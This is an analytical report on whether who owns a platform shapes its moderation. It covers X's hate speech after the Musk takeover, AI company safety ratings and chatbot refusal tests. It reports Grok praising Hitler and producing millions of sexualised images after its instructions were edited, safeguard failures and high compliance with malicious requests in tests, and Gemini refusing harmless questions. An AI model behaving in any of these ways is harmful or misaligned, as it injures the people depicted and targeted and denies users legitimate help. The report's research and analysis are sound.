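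The company also disbanded the outside council that advised it on moderation and restored several influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate. In April 2023 it deleted the protections for transgender people from its policy on hateful conduct. X described its general approach as "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning it would leave more hateful posts online but show them to fewer people.

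X published code for its recommendation algorithm in March 2023 but disclosed less in other respects. Twitter had shared data on state-backed propaganda accounts until 2022, but X ended the practice, according to *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025). X also cut off the data access that academics had used to study the network, and Hickey and colleagues lost theirs partway through their research.

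### Hateful posts and fake accounts

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an early study, followed users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. It found that the proportion of hate speech in their posts quadrupled immediately after the sale. The increase could have been a brief reaction to the sale, in celebration or protest.

Hickey and colleagues examined English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023, when Musk stepped down as chief executive. They collected posts containing known slurs during random five-minute periods each day, then used software that scores text for toxicity to remove the milder posts and the sexually explicit ones. They read 100 of the remaining posts and found 91 clearly harmful. For comparison, they also collected posts containing ordinary words such as "thing".

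| Estimated weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with racist slurs | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with homophobic slurs | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with transphobic slurs | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Posts containing ordinary words | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

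Hateful posts peaked during a week in April 2023, amid a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Excluding that week, they still rose by 44%. The figures for each kind of slur already exclude the week when that kind peaked.

Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were falling. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the sale, so they used likes instead. The average hateful post received 2.4 likes before the sale and 2.7 afterwards. If X had been hiding such posts effectively, that number should have fallen. But likes are only a rough guide to views, and X may have needed time to put its policy into effect.

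Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that used identical strings of hashtags, reposted the same material or were active at the same times. The number of posts from these accounts did not change significantly after the sale. But randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots than before, and cryptocurrency promotion rose sharply.

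None of this proves that X's new policies caused the rise in hate speech. The rise began shortly before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected looser rules. If so, it was an effect of the sale but not of anything Musk had yet done as owner. The American midterm elections, held within two weeks of the takeover, may also have contributed. The study of Sinclair compared its stations with others in the same cities, but Hickey and colleagues had no second social network from which to estimate what would have happened without a sale. They make no definite causal claim.

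### How strict the old Twitter was

Musk's defenders argue that the earlier rules suppressed legitimate speech. Their best-known example is from October 2020, when Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, three weeks before the presidential election. Twitter reversed the decision within two days, and Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, later called it a mistake. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that contentious users received more engagement after the sale. Critics would count this as harm, while defenders would see it as the end of unfair treatment. Most of the slurs Hickey and colleagues counted are legal in the United States, so an owner who wants to allow all legal speech would expect more of them.

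Twitter left most hateful tweets online even before its sale. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of eight languages label 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, five weeks before the sale. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, including some that called for mass violence. After adjustment for other features of the tweets and their authors, hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, compared with 29 points for scams.

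Tonneau and colleagues treat this as describing Twitter before the sale, but Musk owned the company for most of those five months. They also cite an earlier estimate, which is better evidence about the previous owners, that Twitter had removed only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 a month after they were posted. Leaked documents put Facebook's removal rate at about 5% in 2021. Twitter, which had dispersed shareholders, and Facebook, which its founder controlled, both had strict written rules that they seldom enforced.

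These figures make it hard to argue that the old Twitter removed hateful opinions on a large scale. They do not fully address the complaints of Musk's defenders, which are mostly about a few prominent accounts and news stories that a random sample of tweets would almost certainly miss.

### The reach of the owner's own posts

Researchers have clearer evidence that the network favoured Musk's account. In February 2023, news reports claimed that Musk had told about 80 engineers to boost it after his Super Bowl post drew less attention than President Biden's. Musk disputed the reports. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts jumped between 13 and 16 February, while views of Biden's did not. People who saw Musk's posts were as likely to like them as before, so the posts had not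 become more appealing.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had collected the feeds of 806 American users that month. For each person, they recorded the posts Twitter's algorithm chose and a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts the person followed. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues analyzed the feeds of 376 of these users, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones, while Biden's official account appeared in 74 and 68. The data include some of the disputed days, so they may overstate Musk's usual advantage.

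The algorithm also gave right-leaning accounts more exposure, but this advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it. They conclude that the algorithm did not necessarily favour these accounts because of their politics. But Musk's attention is one way an owner can influence a network, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect of ownership from the result.

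Views of Musk's posts rose again after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found a 138% increase, compared with 57% for other prominent political accounts. They could not tell whether X had changed its algorithm, and an endorsement by X's owner would have attracted readers anyway.

It is less clear that the sale changed the political slant of the network as a whole. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 American users completed seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned algorithmic or chronological feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect,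 partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. These results do not show that Musk made the algorithm conservative, and earlier research cited in the paper found that it already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

### Explanations other than ownership

Within weeks, Twitter had a new owner, a new chief executive, large debts and a much smaller staff. The debts could explain some of the staff cuts, since any buyer who borrowed that much would have needed to save money. Meta also announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, without a change of owner. But restoring banned accounts and deleting protections for transgender people saved little money and risked offending advertisers. A buyer worried mainly about repaying the banks would have had good reason to avoid both.

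Musk's ownership is harder to separate from his management because he was also chief executive until June 2023. The old board could have hired a chief executive with the same opinions, but it could also have dismissed that person when revenue fell.

Meta is the best evidence that a platform can loosen its moderation without a change of owner. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limit automatic removal mostly to illegal and severe material. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals might have been mistakes. The announcement came two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, so critics suspected that Meta wanted to please the new administration.

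Politics explains Twitter's changes less well. Musk loosened the rules in 2022 and 2023, when Biden was president and the government had no obvious wish for looser moderation. Ownership could still have mattered at Meta, because Zuckerberg did not need other shareholders to agree. Both cases fit the prediction that companies controlled by one person can change course suddenly. Twitter changed when Musk took control, while Zuckerberg already controlled Meta and changed his position.

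### Why losing advertisers did not restore the old rules

Advertising brought in about nine-tenths of Twitter's revenue before the sale, so advertisers should have had great influence. Musk promised them in October 2022 that Twitter would not become a "free-for-all hellscape", but many left anyway. Quarterly advertising revenue fell by about two-thirds, from $1.08 billion at Twitter in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million at X in the same quarter of 2026 (Kirkland, 2026, *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*).

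Advertising revenue was still falling in 2024, when it dropped by $595 million, a decline SpaceX attributes to the loss of advertising partners. It rose by $116 million in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was $83 million lower than a year earlier. Some advertisers left for reasons other than moderation. In November 2023, companies including Apple and Disney stopped advertising after Musk himself endorsed an antisemitic post.

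The debt made these losses harder to absorb, because X owed interest whether or not advertisers returned. Musk made some concessions. In June 2023 he appointed Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising sales at the broadcaster NBCUniversal, as chief executive, and the promise to limit the reach of hateful posts was partly meant to reassure brands. But in 2024 X sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott.

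At a listed company with dispersed shareholders, such a fall in revenue would have lowered the share price, and the chief executive would probably have lost the job. Nobody could dismiss Musk. The banks could demand their money if X missed a payment, but they had no say over its rules, and Musk was rich enough to keep X going.

Better moderation would have cost far less than the lost advertising revenue. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that having people review the tweets that software ranked as most likely to be hateful could prevent 80% of users' exposure to hateful English tweets for about 1.3% of yearly revenue, or about $66 million based on Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.1 billion. The gap in advertising revenue between 2022 and 2026 is equivalent to nearly $2.9 billion a year. An owner who cared only about profit would have spent the $66 million if it had even a small chance of bringing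 back a tenth of those sales. It is more likely that Musk valued looser rules enough to give up revenue for them than that he believed the spending had no such chance.

X's revenue from subscriptions and data licensing rose by $247 million in 2024, replacing about two-fifths of the advertising revenue it lost that year. This fits Liu, Yildirim and Zhang's prediction that subscription-funded networks are less likely to moderate. But X loosened its rules before its revenue shifted, so the shift looks more like a result of the policy than its cause.

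Advertisers had even less effect on Meta, which did not suffer a comparable loss after January 2025. Twitter had relied heavily on large brands that worry about their image. Meta also sells ads to millions of small businesses, many of which have no equally good way to find customers.

### The mergers with xAI and SpaceX

In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in exchange for shares. Musk valued X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. He controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had tested that price. The merger gave xAI a large supply of posts for training Grok, and gave X's investors a stake in a business that could raise money more easily.

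Merging X with xAI did not remove the debt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes the combined company as owing billions of dollars and earning much of its limited revenue from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX took over the combined company in February 2026.

The mergers greatly reduced advertisers' influence. By Kirkland's figures, X's advertising made up about 5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Losing every advertiser would cost SpaceX less than a tenth of what it earns from Starlink.

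Musk holds 82% of the votes, which now gives him the final say over both X's rules for its users and Grok's rules for its answers. Grok also replies to users publicly on X, so changing the chatbot's instructions can alter what people see there within hours.

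## Ratings and tests that compare AI companies

Twitter's sale is evidence about one owner and one network. To find out whether AI companies differ by type of owner, researchers have to measure many companies in the same way. Several groups publish ratings that do this, and others have asked chatbots from different developers the same questions.

### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted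 the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

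SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only what companies write in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so even Anthropic's framework leaves out much that its competitors already promise. In an earlier SaferAI rating, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

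Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure rather than safety. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they publish about their training data, models and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is older than the Safety Index and reflects his judgement alone of what matters. Unlike the Index, it includes Microsoft.

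### Scores under different owners

The table groups companies by who controlled them when the ratings appeared. Anthropic and SpaceX were still private when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Who controls the company | Company | Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
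|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission guardian | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 27% | 46 |
| Mission guardian | OpenAI | C (2.28) | 17% | 35 |
| Two founders jointly | Alphabet (Google) | C (2.01) | 21% | 41 |
| One founder | Meta | D+ (1.32) | 5% | 31 |
| One founder | SpaceX (xAI) | F (0.65) | 3% | 14 |
| One founder | DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1% | 32 |
| Partnership of managers | Alibaba | D- (0.87) | Not rated | 26 |
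| Founders and outside investors | Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not rated | Not rated |
| Founders and outside investors | Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | 18 |
| Dispersed shareholders | Microsoft | Not rated | 3% | Not rated |
| Dispersed shareholders | IBM | Not rated | Not rated | 95 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission guardians, came first and second in the Safety Index, 0.38 points apart. But Google was only 0.27 points behind OpenAI, and the largest gap, 0.69 points, was between Google and Meta. Google therefore belongs with the leaders, although it has neither a trust nor a nonprofit parent.

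Google's result also counts against the prediction that companies under nonprofit control will test more thoroughly for rare disasters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all received a C+ for risk assessment. The grades are coarse, and two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of dangers. Even so, Google was much closer to OpenAI than to Meta (D+) or xAI (D-).

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although their founders, Zuckerberg and Musk, controlled them throughout. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it reshuffled its leadership, but they found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. This fits the prediction that founder-controlled companies will differ widely and change suddenly.

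Companies with dispersed shareholders appear near both ends of the ratings. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the three years of the Transparency Index, while Microsoft, which then relied mainly on OpenAI's models, got 3% from AI Lab Watch. IBM's openness may have more to do with its customers than its shareholders, since a bank that builds its own service on a model has good reason to ask what went into it. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies selling only to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models.

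Business customers do not seem to demand promises about preventing catastrophes. Cohere and Anthropic both sell mainly to businesses, and both depended on private investors when SaferAI rated them, but Anthropic's safety framework scored four times as high as Cohere's.

### Whether chance could produce the ranking

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rated eight companies, and the two with mission guardians came first and second. If ownership had no effect and every ordering were equally likely, two particular companies would take the top two places once in 28 times (3.6%), because eight companies form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. Many social scientists would treat a probability that low as evidence of a real difference. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, which form 36 pairs, so the probability falls to 2.8%.

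The second result adds little to the first, because both editions rated almost the same companies with almost the same reviewers. AI Lab Watch also placed Google between Anthropic and OpenAI. This is much weaker evidence, because if the rankings were random, two particular companies out of seven would do at least that well 9.5% of the time (2 of 21 possible pairs).

Other ways of grouping the companies fit the ranking about as well. The top four companies in July 2026 were all American. Five of the nine are American, so this would happen about one time in 25 if the ranking were random. The other four, from China and France, all publish the weights of many of their models, which could also explain their low scores. Whitehead (2026) reports that such open-weight models did worst in a separate comparison, described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

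Companies' places in the ranking most closely match whether they answered the institute's survey, which has nothing directly to do with ownership. The five companies that answered took the first five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. xAI had answered the survey for every earlier edition that included one, but it did not answer this time and fell three places. Answering might raise a company's score, or careful companies might be more willing to answer.

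### Why a mission structure may not be the cause

Part of the link between structure and score exists because the Future of Life Institute includes company structure among its 37 indicators. It was already using this indicator in summer 2025. Reviewers consider whether a company's legal form lets it put safety ahead of profit. Their evidence sheet describes Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation at length, while the entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba contain only the words "For-profit company".

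This does not explain all of Anthropic's lead. Company structure is graded under governance, along with three indicators on whistleblowing, and removing governance entirely leaves the top of the ranking unchanged. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is the average of six domains. Its B for governance is worth between 3.0 and 3.3, so the other five average 2.5 to 2.6. The same calculation gives OpenAI about 2.3 and Google 2.0 to 2.1. However, a reviewer who admired Anthropic's trust might also have graded the company more generously in other domains, and this calculation cannot remove that effect.

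Reviewers can also be misinformed about a company's structure. xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 but quietly gave up that status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 evidence sheet still described it as a benefit corporation. The institute corrected the entry in its next edition, after news of the change became public.

A more serious problem is that founders choose their company's structure, and those who worry about dangerous AI are more likely both to create a trust and to pay for safety tests. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and made safety research the purpose of their new company before the trust existed, so they might have run much the same tests under an ordinary charter. Google DeepMind comes closest to testing this idea, because its founders were already concerned about AI risk when Google bought the company in 2014. Its high score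 under an ordinary corporate parent suggests that the founders' beliefs matter, although Google's wealth could also explain it.

The timing of Anthropic's scores supports the same conclusion. Anthropic led the December 2025 edition with a C+, four months before the trust's directors became a majority of its board, and received another C+ in July 2026. However, its managers may have been careful in 2025 because they knew the trust would soon gain power. The institute also stopped collecting evidence for the July edition seven weeks after the trust gained its majority, which left the new directors little time to change anything.

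OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C after its October 2025 restructuring. The drop may not reflect a weaker mission structure, because its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary for a C+.

A better test would need companies whose careful founders chose an ordinary structure, or companies where a mission guardian was imposed on founders who did not want one. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general partly resemble the second case, but no other company has made such agreements.

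### Published promises and actual conduct

If two companies run identical safety tests and only one publishes the results, that company will get the higher rating. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues likewise scored whether a company's framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it.

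A company's owners may also affect what it publishes, separately from what it does. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Cautious lawyers at a listed company might insist on such wording even if the engineers intended to pause.

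Companies' scores change when reviewers look at outcomes. The Safety Index grades its current harms domain mainly on benchmark results and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this domain, although neither had published a safety framework. Meta, which had published one and ranked above both overall, got a D-. xAI got an F, partly because users had used Grok to generate sexual images of real people, including children.

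Whistleblowing shows a similar gap between policy and practice. The institute scored Anthropic's policy 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Meta's 4.7, so having a mission guardian made almost no difference to the scores. Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had treated some internal critics worse than their policies suggest.

Direct tests of safeguards give better evidence about conduct. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI found that safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not. This again favours the mission-governed companies, but chance alone would put those two ahead of the other two one time in six.

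Gray Swan had published 78 reports on individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by late November 2026. On the tracker's measure of safeguards against chemical misuse, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed 5.7%. Gray Swan has a tie to one of the companies it rates, because its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. For comparing the effects of ownership, the sample is also smaller than the number of models suggests, because models from the same company share an owner.

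### What different chatbots refuse

Comparisons by subject do not show the consistent strictness or permissiveness that one might expect from a company's chatbot if ownership determined content moderation. Most of these comparisons cover models from 2025 or early 2026, which companies have since replaced.

Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. Gemini also tended not to answer harmless questions, such as requests for statistics, while Claude was the most likely to answer directly. Google was the strictest of the three, as theories of social networks would predict for a company that depends on advertising. But Google also faces more lawsuits and regulators than a younger company, which could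 also make it stricter.

Huiqian Lai (2025) of Syracuse University asked four chatbots to take part in sexual role play. Claude refused every request, DeepSeek was the most willing, and ChatGPT and Gemini came in between. The trust could explain Claude's refusals, but so could Anthropic's business customers, equally well, because they have little use for an erotic chatbot.

For *Killer Apps* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten usually gave some help, and only Claude reliably tried to discourage the attacker. Meta's chatbot and Perplexity, a venture-backed search service, helped most often. Meta's advertisers would not want to be associated with such answers, but they may never see them because the conversations are private. On a social network, anyone can screenshot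 an advertisement beside an offensive post.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies meant to protect their missions, but their rules on violence and sex differ. OpenAI's ChatGPT was among the eight chatbots that usually helped.

### Chinese developers under the same law

Comparing Chinese companies helps separate the influence of owners from that of the state, because the companies have very different owners but must obey the same government. Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek from the profits of a hedge fund. Baidu, which makes the chatbot Ernie Bot, is a listed search company whose founder holds shares with extra votes. Baichuan was a venture-backed start-up. If all three avoid the same political subjects, the state is probably a stronger influence than the owners.

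According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese law, national rules require companies to register their algorithms, assess a model's security before releasing it and make it refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and loss of the licence to operate. Regulators judge companies against a nominally voluntary technical standard. Under a 2024 version, companies were supposed to check that their model declined at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

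In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama each refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models as a group, which included Baichuan's, refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. DeepSeek and Baidu have very different owners, but their refusal rates were about four percentage points apart, compared with a gap of about 30 points between either company and the American ones.

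Companies with similar refusal rates may have refused different questions. Some refusals may also result from the training data, since censors had already removed much political discussion from the Chinese internet. That would still be an effect of the state rather than of the company's owners.

State rules do not control everything a Chinese chatbot says. They also prohibit obscene material, but in Lai's English-language test DeepSeek was the most willing of the four chatbots to produce it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests in a test, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek was thus stricter about politics than about misuse, perhaps because the Chinese government cares more about political speech in Chinese than about what foreigners do with a downloaded model.

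According to the institute, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks. The law may also explain this, since the institute says China has no binding national rules on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The three companies' overall scores differed by only 0.41 points despite their different owners, while the five American companies' scores differed by 2.01. Federal AI rules in the United States are less detailed than China's, so American companies have more freedom to differ and ownership can matter more. The law is not the only explanation, because Mistral had no published framework either, although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States.

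### Whether chatbots share their owners' politics

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable each description was. The results differed between Chinese and Western models, and among Western models from different companies. But "creators" includes the staff who write the rules, the people who grade sample answers and the people who wrote the training text, so the study cannot isolate the influence of a company's owner.

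A stricter test is whether a chatbot leans towards the known opinions of the person who controls it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. They judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. xAI's models were judged the second most slanted, although Musk, who controls the company, had supported Trump's 2024 campaign and promised a chatbot without the left-wing bias of its competitors.

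In November 2025, Anthropic published its own comparison of how often AI models treated opposing political requests even-handedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic has an interest in such results, though it ranked two competitors above itself. Grok's score was close to Gemini's and Claude's, so on this measure Musk's control had not made Grok noticeably one-sided.

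One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text, most of it written by people with no connection to the companies. A model does not pick up its owner's opinions through ownership alone, so an owner who wants different answers must have staff change the model's training or instructions.

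## Case histories of what chatbots may say and show

Elon Musk's staff have repeatedly changed Grok's instructions, sometimes within days of a complaint from Musk. Unlike ratings, case histories can show who asked for such a change and what ended it. But journalists and lawyers mostly investigate failures, so the record contains few decisions that companies got right.

### Grok's political instructions

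A system prompt is the written instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, much faster than they can retrain a model. xAI promises that Grok will be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

Musk did not openly ask for every change. In February 2025, Grok's prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee, who he said had made the change without approval. In May, Grok kept raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed another unauthorised change. Both changes suited Musk, but if these accounts are true, the cause was poor supervision rather than an owner's order, and a single employee could alter what millions of people read.

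Musk's role is clearer in the events that followed. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update over the first weekend of July added instructions for Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that opinions taken from the media were biased. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and repeating stereotypes about Jews. That day, xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness and stopped Grok's text replies on X. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot.

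Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company apologised and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, traced the problem to outdated code in an update made late on 7 July. Musk may never have seen the new instructions, but they came shortly after he publicly promised to change Grok's answers.

xAI kept changing Grok's instructions after the apology. Users had noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded that xAI then instructed it not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". On 15 July, xAI also restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

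The New York Times measured the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompt (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). Editing a prompt is therefore a fast but imprecise way to make a chatbot's answers reflect its owner's opinions.

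An owner can influence a chatbot's answer to a single question. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The two versions had the same owner but different customers, so business customers may have limited how far Musk's preferences spread. Alternatively, xAI may have seen no need to supply a system prompt because businesses usually write their own.

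### Sexualised images of real people

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, as Gold noted for CNN in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. But xAI also sold sexual content as a feature, offering a "spicy" mode for making images and videos. Musk argued in August 2025 that similar material had helped earlier technologies such as VHS tapes succeed.

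*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the most detailed account of who loosened the limits. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. After leaving a government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. xAI had once told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by that summer it was letting some of them label such material for training. It also released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion instructed to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

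Staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures of children and celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI. A source told Gold that Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Three employees who had worked on safety announced their departures around the same time. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites another former employee, who said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

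Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one newsroom, but their accounts are consistent with Musk's public statements. Musk, xAI and X did not answer the Post's detailed questions, and xAI sent CNN an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph in someone else's post, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

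| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which implies 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% were sexualised, or just over 3 million in all |
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | More than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53% of the images of people showed minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

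The first two estimates differ partly because the Times counted only images of women, while the Center also included men and children. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its figure includes pictures that few courts would consider illegal. Some adult performers had also asked Grok for images of themselves.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Given chance variation in a sample of that size, the total could be anywhere from roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Musk replied that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, which does not contradict the estimate because a sexualised image need not show nudity.

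On 8 January, X first limited the public image tool to paying users. Critics said it was now charging for abuse. The following week X barred everyone from using Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothes, but the ban did not cover Grok's own app and website. xAI later promised to block such images there too wherever they were illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them.

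The first limit came after India had ordered X to review the chatbot and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had contacted the company, but before any country had blocked Grok. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia did so within a day, according to the Lowy Institute, and the Philippines followed. Dataconomy reported that Malaysia and the Philippines restored access on 23 January, and that Indonesia did so about a week later on condition that the violations stopped.

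Apple also applied pressure in private, while US senators were urging it to remove X and Grok from its store. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* draws on a letter Apple later sent to senators. Apple rejected a first update because the changes were too small. It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved Grok only after further changes. Apple's threat probably mattered more to xAI than a block in one country, because removal would have cut Grok off from new iPhone users everywhere.

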